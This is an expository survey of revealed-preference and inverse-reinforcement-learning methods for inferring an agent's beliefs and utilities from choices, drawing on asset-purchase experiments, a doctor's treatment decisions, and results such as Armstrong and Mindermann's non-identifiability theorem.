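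There were three states. In ten of the decisions, the first account paid in state 1 and the second in states 2 and 3. In the other ten, the first paid in states 1 and 2 and the second only in state 3. The students completed the set twice. In one version, the state was the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 30 red, yellow and blue chips in unknown proportions. In the other, it was whether a simulated stock price rose, fell or stayed roughly level.

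The researchers also ran the stock version with a panel of the US population. Of the 764 people who completed it, the main analysis covers the 501 who used a desktop or laptop. The table gives the share of people whose choices passed each test.

| | Some utility function | A single probability distribution | Expected utility | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, stock price | 58.3% | 48.0% | 0% | 0% |
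| Students, bag of chips | 66.9% | 62.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| US panel, stock price | 44.3% | 39.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The second column gives figures for a looser theory, in which people rank portfolios by the chances of different payoffs but need not maximise expected utility. The test checks only some of that theory's requirements, so the true figures may be lower. Under the cautious model, the agent again judges each option by the worst case in a range of probabilities.

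About half of these people chose as if they maximised something, but almost none chose as if they maximised expected utility. Small mistakes don't seem to explain the difference. Most people did buy less of an asset when its relative price rose, but not consistently enough to fit expected utility, and making their choices fit required large changes in belief. The changes needed were almost as large under the cautious model, which rationalised the choices of only one more person in the whole study.

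The tests assume risk aversion, so a few people may have failed because they liked risk. That probably explains few of the failures, because Echenique and colleagues (2018) found that people in similar experiments rarely put everything into one asset, as risk-lovers would. Another concern is that only four people in the panel received money based on their choices. But the students, who were all paid for one of their decisions, deviated from expected utility by about as much.

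### Experiments with three assets

When the chances are known, even a single purchase can be a clear mistake. Suppose two states are equally likely, and two assets pay the same amount per unit, each in a different state. Someone buys 1 unit of the asset that costs $1 per unit and 2 units of the one that costs $2 per unit. Swapping the quantities would give the same chances of the same payoffs for $4 instead of $5. Economists say this purchase violates stochastic dominance, because the person could have had better chances of higher payoffs for the same money.

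In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) asked how much of people's departure from expected utility comes from mistakes like this. They had 168 students each make 50 purchases of three assets, knowing that the three states were equally likely. Nobody's choices fitted expected utility exactly, and only 27 students passed Afriat's test. When budgets could be shrunk by up to 5% in the analysis, some utility function fitted the choices of 63.1% of the students, one that respects stochastic dominance fitted 28.0%, and expected utility fitted 16.1%.

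For 85.1% of the students, requiring consistent preferences and respect for dominance reduced efficiency more than the further requirement of expected utility did. Most rival theories were designed to explain choices like those in Allais's lotteries, but they also impose the first two requirements, so they cannot explain the larger loss.

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis for unknown probabilities, using an experiment that Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. Its 154 subjects knew that state 2 had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was divided between states 1 and 3. If someone buys more of the state 2 asset than of a cheaper state 1 asset, then under any single probability distribution, state 1 must have a probability below 1/3. If the same person later buys more of the state 2 asset than of a cheaper state 3 asset, state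 3 must also have a probability below 1/3. These probabilities can't both be below 1/3, because they must add up to 2/3, but the two purchases can still pass Afriat's test.

No subject's choices fitted expected utility exactly, and 20 subjects passed Afriat's test. The subjects' scores for expected utility did not differ significantly from those of the students who knew all the chances. But in this experiment there was more behaviour for models with several probability distributions to explain. The table shows how many subjects had an efficiency score above 0.9 under different assumptions.

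| Assumption | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| Extra weight on the better or worse of the two uncertain payoffs | 39.6% |
| Equal probabilities and respect for dominance | 44.8% |
| Whichever of the previous two fits the subject better | 50.0% |
| Several possible distributions and respect for dominance | 68.2% |

The tests of expected utility assumed equal probabilities because the experiment treated states 1 and 3 alike. When the researchers tried other probabilities, the average score was about as high at 1/3 as anywhere else, so this assumption probably did little harm.

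These results appear to conflict with the two-account experiments, in which the cautious model added almost nothing. The third asset may explain the difference. Someone who equalises the payoffs of two accounts may dislike risk in general or unknown chances in particular. With three assets, a person can equalise only the two payoffs with unknown chances and still take a risk on the third, as some subjects did. The models also differ, since the weighted model in the table allows people to favour the better uncertain payoff and does not require risk aversion.

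### What a pass reveals

A pass is weak evidence for a theory if people who don't follow it would usually pass too. Polisson and colleagues (2015) reanalysed an experiment in which each subject made 50 purchases of two assets with known chances of paying out. At an efficiency of 0.9, 81% of the subjects fitted some utility function and 52% fitted expected utility. Randomly generated records had almost no chance of fitting either, which makes the test look very powerful.

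For a tougher comparison, Dembo and colleagues (2025) simulated subjects who choose at random, except that their choices are consistent and respect dominance. With two assets, more than 80% of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility. With three, just over 20% did. So a high score in a two-asset experiment is good evidence that someone isn't choosing at random, but poor evidence that they maximise expected utility rather than follow some other sensible rule.

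The same caution applies to artificial agents. Andrews proposes using Afriat's theorem and the Echenique–Saito axiom to evaluate and train language models, since neither requires knowing the right answers. In one study Andrews describes, the early model GPT-3.5 had average efficiency scores above 0.997, higher than those of people in comparable experiments. But the study used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and Andrews suggests that richer tests may be more demanding. A model can also pass while pursuing a terrible goal, because the tests check only whether its choices are consistent.

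Passing even a demanding test shows only that some pair of probabilities and utilities fits the record, and many very different pairs may fit it. Suppose that in the second purchase of rain and sun assets, the agent had bought 4 units of rain and 3 of sun instead of 3 of rain and 4 of sun. The record would then pass the Echenique–Saito test, and the probability of rain could be any value that is at least 2/3 but less than 1. If it is 2/3, the agent may be only slightly risk-averse. If it is 0.9, an extra dollar must be worth at least 40.5 times as much to the agent when its payoff is $10 as when its payoff is $40, because otherwise the agent would have put more money on rain.

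To find this range, the analyst can repeat the test with the probability fixed at different values and keep the values that pass. Further purchases would narrow it. If the utility function has no kinks, a single purchase of equal amounts identifies the probability, because the marginal utilities are then equal and the price ratio equals the odds. A kink at that payoff would allow other probabilities.

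A record that cannot refute expected utility can still narrow the admissible set. The first purchase, 2 units of rain and 1 of sun, cannot refute expected utility on its own, because an agent who values every dollar equally and thinks rain twice as likely as sun would be indifferent between all the ways of spending the $5. But if the analyst already accepts that the agent is risk-averse and maximises expected utility, the purchase rules out every probability of rain below 2/3.

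If the record fails the test, no pair of probabilities and utilities is admissible. Standard statistical methods will still produce an estimate of the agent's risk aversion, but Echenique and colleagues (2018) call such estimates meaningless, even for people who come close to passing Afriat's test. In data from three large surveys, they found that people whose choices were far from expected utility had much higher estimated risk aversion than people whose choices were close to it. Afriat's efficiency score showed no such relationship, so an analyst who relied on it would have had no warning that the estimates were unreliable.

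## What if the analyst does not know what the agent saw, or the agent makes mistakes?

In the experiments with assets, the analyst could see everything the buyers saw. But a doctor usually knows things about a patient that aren't in the record, such as how the cough sounds. If two patients have identical charts and only one gets antibiotics, the doctor may have noticed a difference between them or may have been careless.

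### Inferring utilities without seeing the evidence

*A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2015) works out when a record like this fits an agent who updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem and maximises expected utility. The analyst never sees the agent's evidence, but has to know how common each state is and how often the agent chooses each act in each state. For the doctor, that means following up the patients to find out who had pneumonia.

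Write μ(s) for the probability of state s before the agent sees any evidence, and P(a|s) for how often the agent chooses act a when the state is s. For every act a that the agent sometimes chooses and every alternative b, the record must satisfy

Σ μ(s)P(a|s)[u(a,s) − u(b,s)] ≥ 0

This means that the agent could not have done better by switching to b on every occasion when it chose a. Given what the agent saw before each choice of a, a must have had at least as high an expected utility as b, and averaging over those occasions gives the condition. Conversely, if a record satisfies the condition, at least one kind of evidence explains it. The agent could have seen only a recommendation to choose a particular act, and following that recommendation would have been optimal.

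Suppose a quarter of the doctor's patients have pneumonia, and the doctor treats 80% of them and 20% of the others. Out of 100 patients, that gives:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 20 | 15 |
| Not treated | 5 | 60 |

If the doctor had left all 35 treated patients untreated, there would have been 15 fewer needless treatments and 20 more missed cases. The doctor treated them, so 20k must be at least 15, where k is how many times as bad the doctor considers a missed case as a needless treatment. This means k is at least 0.75. Treating the other 65 patients as well would have prevented 5 missed cases and added 60 needless treatments. The doctor didn't treat them, so 5k is at most 60 and k is at most 12.

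The analyst can infer less about k from the decisions of a better-informed doctor. If the doctor treated 95% of the patients with pneumonia and 5% of the others, k could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 57, because hardly any decisions would involve a trade-off between the two mistakes.

With only two states and two acts, the condition is easy to satisfy. A doctor who wants to treat the ill and spare the healthy fails it only by treating healthy patients more often than ill ones. But satisfying it does show whether the doctor prefers to treat the ill or the healthy. Bhatt (2025), in *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, proves a result implying that no doctor who preferred to treat the healthy and neglect the ill could have produced the table above, whatever evidence that doctor had.

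The condition can also keep an analyst from mistaking a change in what an agent notices for a change in what it wants. In an example from Caplin and Martin's 2011 draft of the paper, a better and a worse prize are randomly assigned to two positions, here called left and right, with both arrangements equally likely. The agent picks left 90% of the time when the better prize is there and 70% of the time when it isn't. It therefore gets the better prize 90% of the time in one arrangement and only 30% in the other, as if its preference had reversed. But when it picks left, it gets the better prize 0.9/1.6 = 56% of the time, and when it picks right, 0.3/0.4 = 75% of the time. In both cases, switching would make it less likely to get the better prize, so its choices fit an agent who always prefers that prize but has trouble telling which one it is.

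*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) applies the condition to an experiment by Dean and Neligh. People saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. Their combined answers satisfied the condition. Accuracy rose from 67% to 75% as the reward for a correct answer rose from a 5% to a 95% chance of a cash prize. People apparently look harder when more is at stake, so an analyst can't assume that the doctor is equally well informed about a mild cough and a suspected case of drug-resistant tuberculosis. The paper also mentions an algorithm that identifies pneumonia from chest X-rays, whose predictions satisfied the condition too.

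Like Lu's method, all of this assumes that the agent knows how common each state is. If the doctor's own odds before seeing a patient are o, whatever the real frequency, the table shows only that

1/4 ≤ o × k ≤ 4

With the true odds of 1/3, this gives the earlier range of 0.75 to 12. A doctor who believes that half of all patients have pneumonia would have a cost ratio between 1/4 and 4.

### When the analyst sees only the acts

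Often nobody learns the true state. An analyst may know how often a judge grants bail but not how many of those denied bail would have committed another crime. Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024), in *Revealed Information*, study what an analyst can still infer from the overall frequency of each act.

Suppose the analyst knows only that the doctor treats 35% of patients. If k is 3, the doctor treats when the probability of pneumonia is at least 25%. The average probability is then between 25% and 100% among treated patients, and between 0% and 25% among the others. The doctor's initial probability, before seeing a patient, must be the average of these two averages, weighted by 35% and 65%, so it is between 8.75% and 51.25%. If the analyst instead knows that the initial probability is 25%, the analyst can conclude by the same reasoning only that k is at least 0.4. The upper limit of 12 no longer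 applies, because the analyst has no evidence that the doctor ever missed a case.

If the analyst knows neither the initial probability nor the utilities, the analyst can learn nothing from how often the agent takes each act. Doval and colleagues point out that some initial probability and utilities would always make the agent indifferent between all the acts it takes, and an indifferent agent could take them in any proportion.

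A sequence of acts can be more informative, although it may look irrational at first. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) describes a chief executive who can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. The project returns 4 if the firm invests in both rounds and conditions are good, and nothing otherwise. A chief executive who invests in the first round and then pulls out loses 1 whatever the conditions, so never investing would have been better. But this doesn't show incompetence, because the executive may have received good news before the first round and bad news before the second.

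This can happen to only a limited share of firms. If a share f of firms invest once and pull out, they each lose 1, and the rest can gain at most 2. Investing is worthwhile on average only if 2(1 − f) − f is at least 0, so f can be at most 2/3. If more than two-thirds of a large group of firms pulled out, they could not all have been maximising expected utility with correct expectations. This assumes that each firm gets its own news. If all of them relied on the same forecast and that forecast was wrong, every firm might reasonably pull out.

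In another of their examples, a single choice limits a utility parameter even though the analyst doesn't know what the agent knew. A firm must choose between two technologies. The right one pays 5 and the wrong one 3, and waiting for more information multiplies the payoff by d, which is less than 1. Waiting is worth at most 5d, and picking a technology at random is worth 4 on average, so a firm that waits must have a d of at least 0.8. If 80% of a large group of similar firms waited and then picked the first technology, d would have to be at least 0.91, because information that nearly always leads to the same choice can't be worth much, and firms would wait for it only if waiting cost very little.

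### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

The doctor who diagnosed almost perfectly revealed very little about k. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) generalises this observation. In one example, a traveller may have a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine the traveller after a negative result from a perfectly accurate test, but if the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how one weighs public health against personal freedom.

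In this setting, a decision-maker such as a doctor makes a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether to treat patients. The analyst sees the same information as the doctor and knows how it relates to whether a patient is ill, so the analyst can calculate each patient's probability of illness. The doctor uses the same probabilities and minimises expected loss, and so treats every patient whose probability is at least c = 1/(1 + k). The analyst looks for the probability at which the decisions switch.

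How many decisions this takes depends on how many patients are near the threshold. Suppose that the chance that a patient's probability is within ε above c is at least p_c × ε, and likewise below c. To estimate c to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe m decisions, where

m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(p_c × ε)

The estimate can be off by more than ε only if no patient falls just above the threshold or none falls just below it. Each event has probability at most (1 − p_c × ε)^m, which shrinks quickly as m grows.

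If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to get within 0.05 of the threshold with 95% confidence. For a threshold of 0.25, that puts k between about 2.3 and 4. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, the same precision takes 738 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no other method could do better by more than a constant factor. If every case is clear, p_c is 0, and the analyst cannot identify k from any number of decisions.

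They also allow for a doctor who ignores some of the available information. If the analyst knows that the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the analyst can calculate probabilities from those two measurements and use almost the same method. If the analyst doesn't know what the doctor looks at, the method needs a further technical condition, and the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error may take four times as many decisions. But if the analyst knows only that the doctor's average loss is close to the minimum, the analyst cannot identify k even from an unlimited record of decisions.

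The weakest assumption is that the doctor and the analyst agree about the probabilities. If a doctor overestimates everyone's odds of pneumonia by a factor of two, the doctor will start treating at half the odds the analyst expects, and the analyst will infer a cost ratio twice as high as the real one. Observing more decisions would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong number. Laidlaw and Russell suggest checking whether a doctor applies the same cost ratio to patients with and without insurance, but a difference in the inferred ratios could mean either that the doctor cares less about one group or that the doctor misjudges how often people in that group are ill.

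### Random mistakes

Real doctors don't switch cleanly from never treating to always treating at some threshold. The logit model, also called softmax, allows for mistakes by making better acts more likely without making them certain:

P(a) = e^(α × EU(a)) / Σ e^(α × EU(b))

The sum runs over all the available acts, including a. If α is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as α increases, it picks the best act more reliably. When α is above 0, the worse a mistake is, the less likely the agent is to make it.

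Let h be the harm of a needless treatment, so that the harm of a missed case is k × h. With a probability p of pneumonia, treating is better than not treating by h[pk − (1 − p)], and the odds that the doctor treats are

e^(αh[pk − (1 − p)])

Suppose the doctor treats 40% of patients whose probability of pneumonia is 0.2, and 88% of those whose probability is 0.5. Taking logarithms gives two equations, whose solution is k = 3 and αh = 2, so the analyst learns the cost ratio k exactly. If the doctor never made mistakes, the analyst would learn only which side of the threshold each patient was on.

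But α and h appear only as a product, so the analyst cannot find either one separately. A doctor with an α of 2 and harms of 1 and 3 will treat each kind of patient exactly as often as a doctor with an α of 1 and harms of 2 and 6. The first doctor could be choosing more carefully between smaller harms. The unit of utility was already arbitrary, and estimating the noise doesn't give it a meaning, so an analyst who finds that αh is twice as high for one doctor as for another can't conclude that the first doctor cares more about patients.

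The model also can't distinguish mistakes from private information. If the doctor listens to each patient's cough and the analyst sees only the charts, the doctor's decisions will look random to the analyst, even if the doctor never makes a mistake. The estimated α then partly reflects how much the analyst doesn't know.

### Systematic mistakes

Many human errors are not random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit. An analyst who fitted a logit model to thousands of this person's choices would conclude that they value smoking highly. The model might predict their behaviour very well even though that conclusion is wrong.

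Evans and colleagues model two systematic errors, false belief and a tendency to give too much weight to the near future. For example, an agent that divides the utility of an outcome d days away by 1 + d would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. A naive agent doesn't foresee that it will change its mind when the time comes, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and plans around it.

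Their agents walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, which passes a donut store, and ends up eating donuts. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to a closer branch of the store. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store. Alice's behaviour makes sense if she is naive and likes the cafe somewhat more than the donuts, but not enough to resist them. Beth's makes sense if she has similar tastes but is sophisticated.

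To infer all of this together, the analyst starts with a probability for every combination of utilities, beliefs, type of planning, strength of the bias and amount of noise. The analyst then calculates how likely the observed route is under each combination and updates the probabilities by Bayes' theorem. A conclusion about one of these unknowns can depend on a conclusion about another. For example, Beth's route also passes a noodle shop that may be closed. If she thought it was open, she probably wanted noodles, but if she knew it was closed, her route is not evidence of how much she likes them.

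In one test, an agent ate at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, because one of the routes looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same routes, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe, which is too close to half to strongly support the first model. In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations for a single route, and their three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest. As in the candy experiments, these comparisons show only that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's.

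### Can behaviour alone separate goals from mistakes?

Evans and colleagues could infer biases because they considered only a few. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the analyst assumes nothing about how the agent might go wrong. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, the procedure that turns those wants into behaviour, including all its biases.

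They show that any reward function fits any behaviour. For each one, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and simply produces the observed behaviour. Suppose the doctor treats exactly those patients for whom o × k is at least 1. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

| What the doctor wants | How the doctor chooses |
|---|---|
| To treat the ill and spare the healthy | Picks the best act for this goal |
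| To neglect the ill and treat the healthy | Always picks the worst act for this goal |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule |
| To write exactly these prescriptions | Picks the best act for this goal |

More data won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the analyst knows what the agent would do in every situation. The choice of explanation doesn't matter for predicting the doctor's prescriptions, but it does matter to anyone who wants to help the doctor, because the first two explanations call for opposite advice.

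Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns any such program into a program for the agent's behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The last two explanations in the table are about that short, since each consists of that program plus a few instructions. The second explanation is about as short as the first, because it only adds two minus signs, one to the reward function and one to the planner.

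They also argue that the correct explanation of a real person is probably longer than the shortest ones. It would have to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. This part is a conjecture, supported by how much people disagree about what counts as irrational and by the lack of a simple theory so far. The rest of the argument depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest, but only by building that explanation into the language.

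A doctor who always does the opposite of what they want is implausible, but Armstrong also gives a more ordinary example from poker. Alice has four tens, and only one possible hand would beat hers. Bob has raised confidently, so she must either call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold and lose what she has already bet. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to put him in a good mood by letting him win.

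| | Thinks Bob's hand is weaker | Thinks Bob's hand is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win money | Call | Fold |
| Wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

If Alice calls, the analyst can rule out two of the four combinations, but still doesn't know what she believes or what she wants. Asking her may not help, since people have reasons to lie about both poker and attraction. Giving her more options could help the analyst tell the four combinations apart, but a more realistic game would also include more possible beliefs and motives.

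Alice isn't irrational in any of the four cases. Her choice is ambiguous for the same reason as the doctor's, where low odds and a high cost ratio could offset each other. A bystander might separate her beliefs from her goals by secretly offering her a bet on Bob's hand, as long as she cares at least a little about money. A bet could not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's general problem, because the agent's bet could also be a mistake.

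They argue that the analyst must add "normative assumptions" about which goals are plausible and which errors are likely. People often agree about who is being irrational. The theorem applies to human observers too, so these people must share some assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour.

Fairly weak assumptions rule out the strangest explanations. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, the doctor isn't always working against their own goals. But the doctor might still want to write exactly these prescriptions, since a doctor with that goal would succeed every time. To rule that out, the analyst has to assume the doctor cares about what happens to patients rather than about the prescriptions themselves.

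More realistic alternatives are harder to rule out. A doctor with a cost ratio of 3 and accurate beliefs makes the same decisions as a doctor with a cost ratio of 1.5 who overestimates every patient's odds by a factor of two. To choose between these explanations, the analyst needs to know how doctors usually misjudge probabilities, which they might learn by comparing doctors' estimates with what happened to the patients. A wrong assumption about the agent's errors can be worse than no assumption, because it can lead the analyst to infer the wrong goals with confidence.

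Another possible reply is to look at how the agent reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann compare explanations only by their length and the behaviour they produce, but the doctors in the table would reach their decisions in different ways. One weighs the two harms, while another follows a rule without considering harms. Evidence about how a doctor decides could favour one explanation over another even if every prescription is the same. However, if that evidence is what the doctor says about the decision, it is also behaviour, and for anything the doctor might want, there is some planner that would produce those words. The analyst still has to assume that the doctor's words are related to the doctor's reasoning.

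### When no single probability fits

Some choices that look like mistakes are too regular for the logit model. In Ellsberg's best-known example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No single probability distribution fits both preferences. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely, since yellow wins under either bet. Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern either, because under the logit model, someone who chose red over black more than half the time would choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" less than half the time.

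The cautious model from the asset experiments, usually called maxmin expected utility, can explain it. The model judges each act by the worst case in a set of probability distributions. Betting on red has a known chance of 1/3, so a cautious agent who prefers it to black must think black's probability could be lower than 1/3. Betting on "black or yellow" has a known chance of 2/3, so an agent who prefers it to "red or yellow" must think yellow's probability could also be below 1/3, which would put black's above 1/3. The agent's set must therefore include probabilities for black on both sides of 1/3.

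The analyst can find the ends of such a range by comparing bets on the event with bets on a roulette wheel. The doctor who disliked unknown chances answered 20% for a bet on pneumonia and 70% for a bet against it. Under maxmin expected utility, 20% is the lowest probability of pneumonia the doctor considers possible, and 70% is the lowest probability of no pneumonia, so the doctor's range for pneumonia is 20% to 30%.

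An analyst who wrongly assumes a single probability can also get the cost ratio wrong. Suppose another doctor's range for the probability of pneumonia is 20% to 40%, and the utilities are the same as in the earlier roulette-wheel example, so the cost ratio k is 1.5. Treating and not treating both have worse results if the patient is ill, so a cautious doctor judges both by the highest probability, 40%. The odds o are then 2/3, so o × k is 1 and the doctor is indifferent about treating. But the doctor judges a bet on pneumonia by the lowest probability, 20%, which gives odds of 1/4. An analyst who combined the odds from the bet with the doctor's indifference about treating would conclude that the cost ratio was 4.

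The inferred range depends on how cautious the analyst assumes the doctor is. Suppose the doctor who gave the answers of 20% and 70% gives the worst case a weight of 3/4 and the best case a weight of 1/4, instead of considering only the worst case. The same two answers then imply a range of 15% to 35%. A bet on pneumonia is worth 3/4 × 15% + 1/4 × 35% = 20%, and a bet against it is worth 3/4 × 65% + 1/4 × 85% = 70%. So the two answers fit both a very cautious doctor with a fairly precise opinion and a less cautious doctor with a vaguer one.

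## What does behaviour over many steps reveal?

A doctor who sees the same patient every week makes connected decisions, because this week's treatment affects the patient's condition next week. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation it might face. Researchers usually call these situations states, but unlike the states in the doctor's decisions discussed earlier, they depend partly on what the agent has already done.

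Suppose an ill patient has a 75% chance of being well next week with a drug and a 25% chance without it. Patients who recover stay well and need no more treatment. Each week of illness causes harm x, and each week on the drug adds harm y from side effects. The doctor gives harm a week away 80% of the weight of harm now, harm two weeks away 64%, and so on, so the discount factor γ is 0.8.

Prescribing the drug makes this week worse by y but lowers the chance that the patient is still ill next week from 75% to 25%. The value of that reduction depends on what the doctor will do then. If x is 2 and y is 1, a patient who is still ill next week faces a total harm of 3.75 if the doctor keeps prescribing until recovery, but 5 if the drug is about to run out. Today's prescription therefore prevents an expected harm of 0.8 × 0.5 × 3.75 = 1.5 if the doctor can keep prescribing, and 2 if not. To interpret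 a single prescription, the analyst needs to know what the doctor expects from the drug and from later decisions.

### When the analyst knows the beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's utilities from its policy. The analyst is usually assumed to know how likely each act is to lead to each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. Rawat and Rust show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that economists had independently developed very similar mathematics.

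The reward r(s,a) is the utility of a single step in which the agent chooses act a in situation s. The value V(s) is the expected total of all rewards from situation s onwards under the agent's policy, with later rewards discounted. If the policy picks act a in situation s and is the best one available, then for every alternative b,

r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) ≥ r(s,b) + γ Σ P(s′|s,b)V(s′)

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that act a leads from s to s′. Each side adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next. Since the analyst knows the policy and the probabilities, every V is a known weighted sum of the rewards, so the inequalities are linear. If rewards depend only on the situation, they take a compact form, which Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, states for costs instead of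 rewards:

(P_π − P_b)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

Here r lists the rewards, P_π is the table of probabilities under the agent's policy, and P_b is the table for an agent that always chooses b. Multiplying r by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ turns rewards into values.

In the doctor's case, the total harm H of prescribing until recovery satisfies H = x + y + 0.8 × 0.25 × H, so H is (x + y)/0.8. The total harm of never prescribing is x/0.4. Prescribing is therefore best when y is at most x, and an analyst who sees the doctor prescribe learns only that this inequality holds. It also holds for a doctor for whom x and y are both 0, although every policy is then equally good.

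### Rewards that lead to the same policy

Some very different rewards always produce the same behaviour. Take any reward function, choose any number h(s) for each situation, and define

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)h(s′) − h(s)

The agent gains the discounted h of each situation it enters and loses the same amount at the next step. Over a whole sequence, these terms cancel except for −h of the starting situation, which the agent cannot change. Ng and colleagues described this transformation in 1999 and called it potential-based reward shaping.

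For example, take x = 2 and y = 1, and let h be −5 when the patient is ill and 0 when the patient is well. The new rewards belong to a doctor who doesn't care about illness but enjoys prescribing:

| | Doctor who cares about patients | Doctor who enjoys prescribing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient ill, drug | −3 | 1 |
| Patient ill, no drug | −2 | 0 |
| Patient well | 0 | 0 |

Both doctors prescribe until the patient recovers, so the analyst could not tell them apart by their choices. The analyst also could not tell them apart by how much each would lose by waiting, because prescribing is better than waiting by 0.5 for both.

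Economists often avoid the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one act in every situation. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If the analyst assumes that doing nothing always has a reward of 0, the only rewards that fit the decisions are those of the doctor who enjoys prescribing, even if the real doctor cares about patients.

The difference matters when circumstances change. If the illness becomes resistant and the drug no longer helps, a doctor who cares about patients stops prescribing it, while one who enjoys prescribing carries on. Rawat and Rust report a general version of this result, a 2021 theorem by Cao and colleagues under which an analyst can identify an agent's rewards up to a constant by observing the agent in two environments where acts have sufficiently different effects.

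Recent work establishes exactly how much ambiguity about rewards remains after observing an agent in a single environment. For agents who follow the logit model, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the analyst can assign any value to each situation at each point in time, and exactly one reward function will then produce the observed policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to continuous situations and acts, and adds that behaviour does not constrain rewards on paths the agent never takes. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data removes the ambiguity if rewards can depend on both situations and acts. If they depend only on situations, behaviour can identify them up to a constant, as long as acts affect what happens next in the right way. The doctor's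 drug meets this condition because it changes the chance of recovery, but an analyst who used this result would have to assume that the doctor doesn't mind side effects.

An inferred reward can still help predict or recommend behaviour in familiar conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a model of drivers' route preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips in 2024. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

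### When the analyst knows the goals

Sometimes an agent's goal is fairly obvious but its beliefs are not. Rawat and Rust mention a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server only wants to win the game. They set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing and placed some restrictions on the form of the beliefs. They could then infer how each server thought serve direction affected the chance of winning.

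A single goal usually leaves many beliefs possible, and even many goals may not be enough to tell them apart. Suppose the analyst could set x and y to any values and watch what the doctor did each time. The doctor would prescribe whenever y was at most x. A second doctor, who thought the chances of recovery were 50% with the drug and 12.5% without it, would compare (x + y)/0.6 with x/0.3 and so prescribe under the same condition, which means no choice of x and y would distinguish the two.

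In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) proves how far this problem extends. With n situations, m acts in each, and some chance of every transition, the beliefs have mn(n − 1) dimensions. Knowing the best acts for every reward r(s,a) leaves n(n − 1) of these undetermined, or 380 out of 1,900 for 20 situations and 5 acts. If the analyst can also attach rewards to the results of acts, the best acts identify the beliefs in every situation where the agent has a choice. For example, a bonus paid only when a treated patient is well the next week is worth more to a doctor who expects 75% of treated patients to recover than to one who expects 50%.

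An analyst who can see the values that an agent assigns to its acts needs far fewer goals. Suppose an act leads to one of two situations, which the agent values at 10 and 4 after discounting. If the agent values the act at 8.2, its probability p for the better situation satisfies 10p + 4(1 − p) = 8.2, so p = 0.7. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to extract beliefs from artificial agents that compute such values. In a small grid of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the agent's beliefs almost perfectly when moves always worked. The method needed 4 goals when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

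### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide range of goals, its acts alone are enough to reveal its world model, meaning the probability of each next situation after each act. The theorem assumes a finite environment whose probabilities do not change over time, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other. It also assumes that the agent always knows which situation it is in, has at least two acts to choose from, and doesn't choose at random.

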